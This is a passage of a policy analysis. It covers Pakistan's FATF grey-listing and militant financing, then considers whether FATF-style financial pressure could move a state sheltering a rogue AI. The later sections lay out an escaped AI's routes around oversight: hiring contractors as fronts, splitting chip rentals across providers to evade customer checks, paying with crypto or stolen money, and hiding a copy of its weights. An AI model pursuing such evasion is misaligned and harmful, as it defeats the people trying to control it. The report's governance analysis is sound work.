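Most accounts of new fundraising concern JeM. The most detailed is an article in *The Cipher Brief* by Siddhant Kishore, a security analyst in Washington. IANS summarises it in *Pakistan's FATF obligations under scrutiny as terror outfits undergo modernization* (2026). Kishore writes that JeM collected small donations through the Pakistani payment apps EasyPaisa, SadaPay and JazzCash, and also received cryptocurrency. He names two organisers, Azhar's brother Talha al-Saif and Azhar's son Hammad (no relation to the minister who led Pakistan's FATF work). The appeals were ostensibly for mosques and aid to Gaza.

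A sympathiser in Multan who sees an appeal on his phone can send 500 rupees to the number given in the appeal. The payment looks the same as a wedding contribution or a loan to a cousin. If the organisers spread thousands of such payments over dozens of accounts in the names of relatives and friends, no single account receives enough to attract attention.

Kishore relies on open-source reporting and on what he calls documented patterns in financial intelligence. IANS, an Indian news agency, reproduces no account numbers, transactions or court records. In its October 2025 report, which Sakshi Post reprinted, IANS says the FATF's July report had flagged the wallets as an emerging risk. The FATF treats digital payments as a growing danger in many countries, which is much weaker than a finding that JeM had used these three apps. In the same report, IANS links terrorist financing to Pakistan's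 National Development Complex, which develops missiles, so it may have confused terrorist financing with weapons financing.

The allegation is still plausible. Organisers who had lost their bank accounts and public collections would naturally try payment apps next. Pakistan can police these apps more easily than cash or hawala, because the central bank licenses the companies that run them, who must identify their customers. Pakistan could answer the allegation convincingly by publishing how many of the groups' app accounts it had frozen.

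The claim about rebuilding is weaker because it is qualified twice. Kishore writes that the money had "reportedly" paid for more than 300 mosques and for repairs to places that India had damaged and that were "historically linked" to LeT training. A repaired mosque at Muridke might be serving LeT, or it might be serving a school that the province now runs. Satellite images can show the repairs, but somebody would have to go inside to find out who is teaching there.

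### Where is Masood Azhar?

Azhar's whereabouts were still disputed in 2026. Pakistan maintains that he is in Afghanistan, which the Taliban denied again in September. Hindustan Times reported that India based its case at the October plenary on this denial, arguing that if Azhar was not in Afghanistan, Pakistan was probably sheltering him and misleading the FATF.

But the Taliban are an unreliable source. Al-Qaida's leader was living in Kabul when an American drone killed him there in 2022, and the Taliban claimed not to have known. They also fought Pakistani troops along the border in October 2025 and had little reason to help Pakistan at the FATF. Hindustan Times itself reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Azhar was believed to have been in Kabul recently and to have travelled to Kunar and Khost, two Afghan provinces on the Pakistani border. This supports Pakistan's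 account more than India's. It also fits what JeM members said in 2022, that Azhar moved back and forth between the two countries with the Pakistani army's knowledge.

Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, a former foreign minister, told Al Jazeera in July 2025 that Pakistan would gladly arrest Masood Azhar if India showed that he was on Pakistani soil. India would have to find him even though its police cannot enter Pakistan, and Pakistan would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

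In September 2026 Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency (FIA) listed Azhar among its most-wanted terrorists. According to Mint's *Masood Azhar's bounty hike* (2026), it raised the reward for him by 2 million rupees to 7 million, roughly $25,000. Hindustan Times says the reward had been 7 million for years. If so, the agency merely repeated an old offer a month before a plenary. Even a real increase would matter less than whether the police were searching for him. Suresh Goel, a retired Indian diplomat, told Mint that Pakistan had made such gestures before to reassure other members.

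### India's campaign and Pakistan's answer

India had been working for a relisting since Pahalgam, and its position in the FATF improved in June 2026. Members approved Vivek Aggarwal, the former head of India's delegation, as the next vice-president, according to US Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force’s June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026). The post does not let India put Pakistan back on the list, as a researcher explained on Pakistani television in RUSI's *No vice president can add a country to the FATF Grey List* (2026), although some commentators thought it did. Similarly, the FATF threatened Pakistan with further action in October 2019 under a Chinese president, even though China was Pakistan's main defender.

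The two governments also argued at the UN, where India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, said in late June that attempts to question the FATF's credibility often reflected "fear of scrutiny" and recommended "credible compliance" instead. Hindustan Times' *India backs FATF in veiled dig at Pakistan* (2026) treats the remarks as aimed at Pakistan, and IANS's *India backs FATF, rebuts Pakistan’s attacks on anti-terror financing body* (2026) presents them as a reply to Pakistani criticism of the FATF. India had itself complained that the FATF was lenient towards Pakistan, so its new confidence in the body's neutrality was partly tactical.

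Pakistan tells India that it has already done what the FATF asked. Ahmed (2026) makes this case well in *India's FATF play and Pakistan's institutional answer*, published in The Express Tribune. He points to the two completed action plans and the 38 good technical grades, and argues that India uses the FATF to show resolve to its own voters. But he concedes that "exit is not immunity" and that results now count for more than laws. He wants Pakistan to compile its investigations, convictions and asset freezes before India sets the terms of the debate, so that a relisting becomes "procedurally unjustifiable".

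This is a sensible defence against a relisting, but it does not answer India's main complaint, because Ahmed never mentions LeT, JeM or Azhar. Pakistan could keep excellent records of suspicious transactions and still be unable to explain how the leader of a UN-listed group has avoided arrest since 2019.

India raised Azhar at the October 2026 plenary, according to Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026). The FATF's new president, Giles Thomson, said afterwards that Pakistan was taking measures against terrorist financing and that the plenary's discussions were confidential. The FATF added no country to the grey list. DNA India had warned that a relisting would be an "uphill task", since India would have to prove its charges and win over other members. China was likely to object, and the United States, which had led the 2018 effort, was now on better terms with Pakistan.

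The FATF members' silence is weak evidence that Pakistan had behaved well. Members would have stayed silent whether they doubted India's evidence or just wanted to avoid a quarrel.

### When is the next evaluation?

Thomson said that the APG would evaluate Pakistan "in a few years". In August 2026 the Pakistani channel SAMAA TV had reported that ten specialised FIA units were already preparing for a "2027" FATF report and that a desk in Karachi was collecting data.

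The official calendar matches Thomson's account. FATF's *Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG)* lists November 2029 as the possible date of the assessors' visit to Pakistan and July 2030 as that of the plenary discussion. The 2027 date may come from the general timetable, since the APG expects to adopt the first reports of its new round that year. It's also possible that Pakistan owes the APG a progress report in 2027, or that the FIA is starting early. The dates could change, because APG members review the order of evaluations every year according to risk.

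On the present schedule, the two visits that determine Pakistan's effectiveness grades will be eleven years apart, with seven of those years falling after the delisting. The FATF could look more closely at cryptocurrency in Pakistan sooner. According to The Tribune, it agreed in October 2026 to start a targeted review and faster follow-up on virtual assets, with priority for jurisdictions where they are widely used. Pakistan has a large cryptocurrency market and could well be among them.

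### Relapse or partial persistence?

In earlier cycles Pakistan released Saeed within months, and his organisation resumed rallies and fundraising under its own name or a new one. Pakistan has not relapsed by that standard. Saeed has probably spent more than seven years in custody, four of them since the delisting. Haqqani's prediction that a court would free him once the pressure eased has not come true so far.

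It is less clear that the FATF deserves the credit for this. The army loses little by keeping an old man in prison, whereas releasing him after Pahalgam would have given India its best argument for a relisting and perhaps for another air strike. Pakistan may have kept him there because its policy had changed, or because it still faced those threats. The survival of the laws is similarly ambiguous, since repealing them would have attracted attention, while leaving them unused against JeM carried hardly any risk.

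Pakistan had restrained JeM too little for the group to relapse in any meaningful sense. Azhar was missing when the FATF delisted Pakistan and still missing four years later.

The most important failure was in preventing major attacks, which was India's main purpose for the pressure, though the FATF never made it a condition of delisting. LeT or its offshoot probably carried out the Pahalgam attack, which killed 26 people. If so, the restraint on major attacks lasted about six years after Pulwama. The restraint therefore only partly lasted, and what remained was mainly what foreign governments could check from outside, such as statutes and the imprisonment of one famous man.

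The end of Saeed's sentence may be a better test of whether the restraint has lasted than anything since 2022. If the sentence expires in 2027, Pakistan will have to release him, bring new charges or find another reason to hold him, and it will probably have to decide at least two years before the APG's assessors arrive.

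## Could similar financial pressure move a state that shelters a rogue AI?

Nobody has publicly identified a state that has sheltered a rogue AI, so any answer has to rest on analogy. Pakistan's four years on the grey list offer one comparison, and North Korea and Iran, which have resisted pressure on the black list for much longer, offer two less encouraging ones. Several researchers have also proposed governing AI along FATF lines, but mostly to deal with governments that regulate their AI companies badly, which is an easier case than a government that knowingly protects an AI from people trying to shut it down.

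Other countries could try to deny a rogue AI money and rented computing power, much as UN sanctions try to deny money to LeT. Or they could put financial pressure on the host state until its government acted, as the grey-listing did to Pakistan.

### Denying the AI money and chips

An AI that has escaped its developers still has to run on someone's chips. Without a state to host it, it must steal computing power or rent it, and renting requires an account, a means of payment and probably a person or company to sign up on its behalf. It may not need much computing power, because running an advanced model takes far less than creating one (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*).

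Banks have to know who their customers are, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed similar checks for companies that rent out computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) also treats these companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, as banks are in the FATF's system. Trager and colleagues would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and bar their operators from serving unlicensed AI firms. The operators would also have to account for the chips they bought and report customers training the most advanced models.

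Suppose a rogue AI persuades a contractor to register a consultancy and rent 200 chips. A cloud provider that checked its customers as a bank does would ask who owned the consultancy, what it did and where its money came from. A month-old firm with one employee, no clients and a very large computing bill ought to look strange, and the provider might turn it away. But the AI could find ten contractors, each to rent 20 chips from a different provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run this way to splitting a payment to stay below a bank's reporting threshold.

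That paper also identifies a more serious limit, which is that financial regulation works through intermediaries such as banks, but computing on an owner's premises need not involve any. A host state could put the AI in a government data centre, power it from the national grid and pay the technicians out of the defence budget. The AI would then not need to rent computing, so foreign cloud providers could not cut it off by refusing it as a customer.

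Denying the AI money would still restrict what it could do outside the host's territory, such as hiring people or buying equipment. Cryptocurrency would be the obvious way for an AI to pay, since anyone can create a wallet without showing a passport. The FATF's main defence is the Travel Rule, which requires exchanges to send the payer's and recipient's identifying details with a transfer. According to The Tribune's *FATF warns criminals exploiting gaps in virtual asset regulation* (2026), 83 per cent of the jurisdictions surveyed had passed Travel Rule laws by July 2026, up from 73 per cent in 2025.

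As in Pakistan, passing the laws was the easier part. CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 51 of 149 jurisdictions were "largely compliant" with the FATF's crypto standards in April. Some criminal networks have begun issuing their own stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of something like the dollar) that are designed to resist freezing. Others use offshore exchanges that no regulator supervises properly, and the FATF (2026) approved a separate report on this gap in February.

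The Tribune reports that the FATF agreed in October 2026 to review crypto sectors, with results due in June and October 2027. Better-supervised exchanges would make it harder for a rogue AI to spend stolen coins, although the reported decisions do not mention rogue AI.

### A hosting regime, piece by piece

Governments could pressure a host state by reusing most of the FATF system, starting with a standard that sets out what a state must do about a rogue AI on its territory. As with terrorist financing, it would be a crime to knowingly give such an AI computing power, electricity, money or staff, whether or not the AI had yet harmed anyone. Data-centre operators would have to report suspicious cases, and the state would need the legal power to disconnect a building within hours.

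A host state could dispute that the AI is rogue. Pakistan could not plausibly have called LeT a government department, but a host could say that the AI, though it may have escaped from a foreign company, now works for the interior ministry and is under control. Evaluators could test this by asking the ministry's operators to shut the AI down in front of them, but a second copy might still be running somewhere else.

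The regime would also need a way to specify which AIs it covered. The demands on Pakistan relied on a UN list of people and groups. A sanctions list might give aliases, a date of birth and a passport number so that banks can identify a person. An AI has none of these, and consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A list could include a digital fingerprint of the file containing the weights, but even slight further training would change the fingerprint. It would be more practical to list the AI's helpers, such as the company that runs the data centre and the officials in charge, along with any known cryptocurrency wallets, because banks already know how to screen for these.

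Any of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, could veto a resolution creating such a list. Even if the resolution passed, one country could still block individual listings if the committee worked by consensus, as the Resolution 1267 committee does. China held up Masood Azhar's listing there for years. Governments could avoid the Council by keeping national lists, as they do under Resolution 1373. A coalition could then act without waiting for everyone, but the host would say its enemies had written the list. Pakistan called its grey-listing political even though the UN had designated the militant groups involved.

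The evaluation would require engineers as well as lawyers, because a country might have an excellent law against hosting rogue AIs without knowing what was running in its data centres. To find out, assessors could ask electricity companies which sites used the most power, compare that list with the official register of data centres, and visit any that were missing from the register.

A state found to be hosting a rogue AI would need an action plan in nearly the opposite order from Pakistan's. The FATF let Pakistan finish the regulatory tasks first and leave action against senior militant leaders until last. A state hosting an AI would urgently need to cut the AI's connection to the internet and stop any training. It could then inventory the chips and copies, delete the copies under supervision, and finally prosecute the officials who had protected the AI.

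If the host refused, members could ban chip sales to it and apply the countermeasures used against countries on the FATF's black list, such as closing their banks' correspondent accounts. But if members had to agree by consensus, as they do in the FATF, the regime would be weakest against powerful states. The FATF has kept Russia's membership suspended since 2023, for example, but has not put Russia on either of its lists.

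### The precedent in weapons financing

The nearest existing precedent is the FATF's rules on the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Isle of Man GSC, the island's gambling regulator, summarises Recommendation 7 as "Enforcing UN sanctions related to weapons of mass destruction". The recommendation requires countries to freeze the assets of people and companies that the Security Council has named for their part in the North Korean or Iranian weapons programmes.

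These rules are part of ordinary grey-list work. In its June 2026 statement, the FATF told Laos to monitor whether its banks and other businesses were complying with them. It told Iraq to get better at detecting evasion, and Bosnia and Herzegovina to ensure that its supervisors could punish breaches. The rules are meant to stop a North Korean front company, for example, from opening an account in Vientiane or Baghdad, and they apply even though none of these three countries is building a nuclear bomb itself.

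A similar recommendation on rogue AI could make it harder for a host state to buy chips and services through third countries. The FATF could add it to its existing evaluations, which cover most of the world, without creating a new organisation.

Recommendation 7, however, was designed to isolate a weapons programme from outside and contains little about persuading the government that runs it. The FATF's only tool for that is its black list. North Korea is on the list, and the FATF's concerns about it include weapons proliferation. The recommendation also relies on the Security Council to name the targets, so a version for AI would face the same vetoes. Vetoes can also weaken existing UN measures, as in 2024, when Russia blocked the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

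### Proposals to govern AI on the FATF model

The idea of an FATF for AI is several years old. Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* recommended it to the G7 for the Hiroshima process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The suggestion was natural because the G7 had created the FATF and seen it expand. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also cites the FATF as a body that monitors whole jurisdictions and in some cases checks that they enforce their own rules.

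Trager and colleagues make the most detailed proposal of this kind, an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each to regulate its own firms. It would probably judge countries' results as well as their laws, as the FATF does with its 11 outcomes. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, so countries that wanted access to members' markets would need certification. Members could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified countries.

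The sanction would therefore be a legal ban on trade, which is much blunter than grey-listing. Members could also find it harder to avoid enforcing the ban. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. They admit that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left. However, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a handful of major players could start it and use trade to draw in the rest.

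The proposal covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. The exclusion makes agreement more likely, since no great power would let foreigners certify its military systems. But a government that wanted to keep a rogue AI would turn to this exclusion first. It could move the AI to an army laboratory and declare it a defence project. Inspectors might object that the army had not built it, but they would have no access to the laboratory.

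In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the FATF's risk group, also favours finance as a model for AI. She considers nuclear arms control the wrong analogy because nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. She wants shared norms, expert panels that assess results, and escalating consequences for countries and companies that fall short. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China would be essential, but would need the support of a wider coalition such as the G20.

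Wagman's distinction works well for ordinary AI companies but less well for a sheltered AI. Once a government takes the AI in, the AI becomes something like a state programme in a guarded facility, and inspectors start to face problems like those of nuclear inspection. Wagman also helped design the FATF's approach and may be inclined to favour it. She says more than 120 countries have adopted its crypto framework, which is hard to reconcile with the 51 that the FATF found largely compliant, unless adoption means little more than having started.

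Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rely much less on finance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate the world's AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are advanced Nvidia chips, would have to keep the excess in a monitored facility. For reluctant states, they propose economic sanctions, along with visa bans, export controls and, if necessary, disrupting a dangerous project. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

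A limit of 16 chips would catch a rogue AI that Trager and colleagues' limit of 1,000 would miss, but enforcing it would require far more intrusive inspections than Pakistan had to accept from the FATF.

### How much the host needs foreign money

Pakistan was vulnerable to financial pressure because it needed the IMF, dollar-clearing banks and foreign buyers for its bonds. A state sheltering a rogue AI would have less reason to comply if it needed them less.

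North Korea and Iran are warnings that such pressure may not be enough. Both were already subject to FATF countermeasures in February 2012, and North Korea has carried out four of its six nuclear tests since then. Iran remained on the black list after the June 2026 plenary, according to U.S. Treasury (2026). It has made some concessions, approving its accession to the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing, but in October 2026 the FATF was still calling on it to criminalise terrorist financing and set up a system of targeted sanctions that met FATF standards.

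The FATF was never the main source of pressure on either country. Both have faced UN and American sanctions far heavier than any Pakistan faced, which makes their resistance more discouraging. Blacklisting may have slowed their weapons programmes by making parts harder to buy, but it has not persuaded either government to satisfy the FATF.

North Korea has also found a way to fund itself. Citing the FATF, KPMG in Cyprus' *Regulatory Insights* (2025) reports that North Korea has been linked to the theft of $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and that only 3.8 per cent had been recovered by June 2025. That left about $1.4 billion before laundering costs. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so that sum could in principle have bought about 45,000 of them. But nobody is supposed to sell these chips to North Korea, so a state that can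 steal money is still vulnerable to a chip shortage.

A rogue AI that was good at hacking could steal money for the state sheltering it, which might offset some of the financial damage that sheltering it had caused. LeT, by contrast, raised donations for itself and reportedly took money from the Pakistani state.

The countries best able to host an AI may also be among the hardest to pressure financially. Running a large AI takes chips, reliable electricity and engineers, and poor countries that depend on the IMF tend to be short of all three. A rich country with many data centres would probably have more to lose from isolation, but it would also have reserves to draw on and trading partners reluctant to punish it.

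### What the AI is worth to the host

For an economy of Pakistan's size, Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate implies that grey-listing would cost about $3 billion in capital flows, and Kida and Paetzold's implies about $25 billion. Pakistan's army valued LeT as a weapon against India, but by 2019 the group had also become a liability because it could start a war. A government might value an AI that could design drugs, break into foreign networks or run its factories at more than either sum. One theft as large as Bybit's would bring in almost half of the lower estimate, or about 6 per cent of the higher one.

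The host state might instead come to fear the AI. The AI would, by definition, have escaped from the people who built it, and the host's generals would have to ask whether they could control it any better. If they found it copying itself onto the army's computers, they would already want to be rid of it, and outside pressure would add to that wish. Something like this seems to have happened with LeT, when FATF pressure reinforced the other reasons Pakistan's army had for restraint.

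Financial pressure would be weakest if the government thought it could not survive without the AI, as North Korea's leaders evidently think about their nuclear weapons. If the AI had become part of the country's defences, the government would see a demand to delete it as a demand to disarm, and more expensive bank transfers would hardly affect its decision.

### Giving up an AI by degrees

Pakistan never had to choose between keeping LeT and destroying it. It could close a clinic, jail a fundraiser and later jail a commander, and get credit from the FATF for each. At the end it still had part of the group. This made bargaining easier, because the army gave up little at each step and the FATF could always ask for another.

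A host state could make similar partial concessions over an AI. It could disconnect the AI from the internet, run it on fewer chips, let foreign engineers watch its work, or stop it from training a successor. Each step would make other countries somewhat safer and could be an item in an action plan.

The plan could fail at the end because the host could easily keep a copy of the AI. Losing leaders and a few dozen fighters weakened LeT, and it would have needed time to replace them. But an AI's weights fit on a handful of drives. If the host deleted every running copy and hid one set of drives, it could restart the same AI at any time with all its abilities intact. That hidden copy could undo the rest of the plan, even though it might count as only a minor gap under the FATF's grading.

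A regime might therefore do better to aim for containment, which means keeping the AI off large clusters and off the internet. A host can meet that goal partially, and outsiders can notice if the host backslides. Deletion could remain the formal aim, as long as nobody mistook a certificate of deletion for proof that the AI was gone.

### Checking that the host has complied

The FATF could not find out whether Pakistan's intelligence agencies were still paying militants. Inspectors looking for an AI would have one advantage, because a large data centre is harder to hide than cash payments. Scher and colleagues propose looking for chips by tracking supply chains, monitoring power consumption, inspecting sites at short notice and listening to whistleblowers. They consider this practical because frontier AI development requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

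These methods work best against an AI that is growing or running on a large scale. Inspectors could confirm with some confidence that a warehouse full of chips had been switched off, but they would struggle to find a few dozen chips in a military hospital and would have little hope of finding a set of drives.

The research is also at an early stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, finds that it is largely unclear how to combine methods so that they cover one another's weaknesses, and that researchers have yet to examine many practical questions in detail. They have mostly studied agreements in which each country accepts some checking so that its rivals will too. A host that had decided to deceive its inspectors would be harder to check.

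### Time

The FATF kept Pakistan on the grey list for 1,576 days. Hafiz Saeed received his first sentence about 19 months after the listing. Those are reasonable periods for reforming a legal system, but AI changes much faster than legal systems do.

METR, which tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time on one of METR's measures at 4.2 months. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that task lengths were doubling roughly every four months. Progress was slower in earlier years, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The table shows how much task lengths would grow at each rate over several stages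 of the FATF process.

| Stage | Length | Growth if doubling every four months | Growth if doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one plenary to the next | 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Usual observation period before a listing | 12 months | 8 times | 4 times |
| Pakistan's listing to Saeed's first sentence | 19 months | Nearly 30 times | 8 times |
| Pakistan's listing to its delisting | 1,576 days | About 7,900 times | About 260 times |

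The last row is useful mainly as a warning against extrapolating too far. METR (May 2026) says its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Multiplying 16 hours by 7,900 gives more than 60 years of a person's working life, and nobody knows whether the trend will last long enough for that figure to be meaningful.

The sheltered AI itself would not necessarily improve at this rate either, because the trend describes successive new models, which companies train with enormous amounts of computing power. A stolen model would stay much as it was unless it or its host could train a better one. After four years it might be badly out of date, and the countries trying to contain it would have newer systems to help them. Task length also does not measure an AI's ability to escape, steal or do harm.

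Financial pressure may also be able to work faster than the FATF's did. The FATF gave Pakistan a sixteen-month deadline and then extended it repeatedly. Once the Pakistani state had decided to act, it could move very quickly, and it sentenced Lakhvi less than a week after announcing his arrest. The government probably spent much of the 19 months before Saeed's sentence deciding whether to act.

Some financial measures are also quick. The FATF's standards require countries to freeze a newly listed person's assets without delay, ideally within hours. A regime for rogue AI could therefore cut off known wallets and suppliers almost at once. Persuading the host government to change course would take longer, and the AI would keep running in the meantime. If the host trained a successor before the next plenary, the action plan would still target the old AI.

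### Deterring a host in advance

All of this assumes that the pressure starts after a government has begun sheltering the AI. Supporters of an FATF for AI could reply that a standing regime would work mainly by deterrence, because most governments would never shelter one if they knew they would lose their correspondent banks and their supply of chips.

There is a good case for agreeing on financial penalties before any state shelters a rogue AI. A government that had not yet taken one in would not depend on it, and so would lose little by turning it away. Local banks and data-centre companies would have strong reasons to report an illegal cluster if their silence could get the whole country blacklisted, and officials would already have the legal power to shut it down. Delay would also matter less, because other governments would have already agreed on the penalties. Pakistan moved fastest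 after the FATF explicitly threatened it in October 2019, which suggests that the threat of a severe penalty can be more persuasive than a moderate one already in force.

Pakistan's case is also evidence against relying on deterrence. Years of UN sanctions and FATF monitoring before 2018 had not stopped Saeed from holding rallies. But LeT was older than most of the rules against it, so Pakistan's army already had a useful group to protect when those rules were made. A rule against hosting rogue AI could at least be in place before any state shelters one.

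Financial pressure would do little to deter a government that was already cut off from the financial system, or one that thought it could keep the AI secret. North Korea, for example, has no correspondent banks left to lose. If such a government took in an AI that every other state had refused, the pressure would still have been useful, because it would have left the AI with one of the worst hosts. North Korea has fewer chips and less electricity to offer than most alternatives.

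A standing regime would also have to be in force before it could deter anyone. The FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency in 2018, and more than seven years later only about a third of the jurisdictions it assessed were largely compliant. At that pace, a hosting standard agreed in 2027 would not reach the same point until about 2034. A few countries that control advanced chips and dollar payments could move faster by acting on their own. They could probably deter a small state, but they would not have comparable leverage over the United States or China, the two countries with the most capacity to host an AI.
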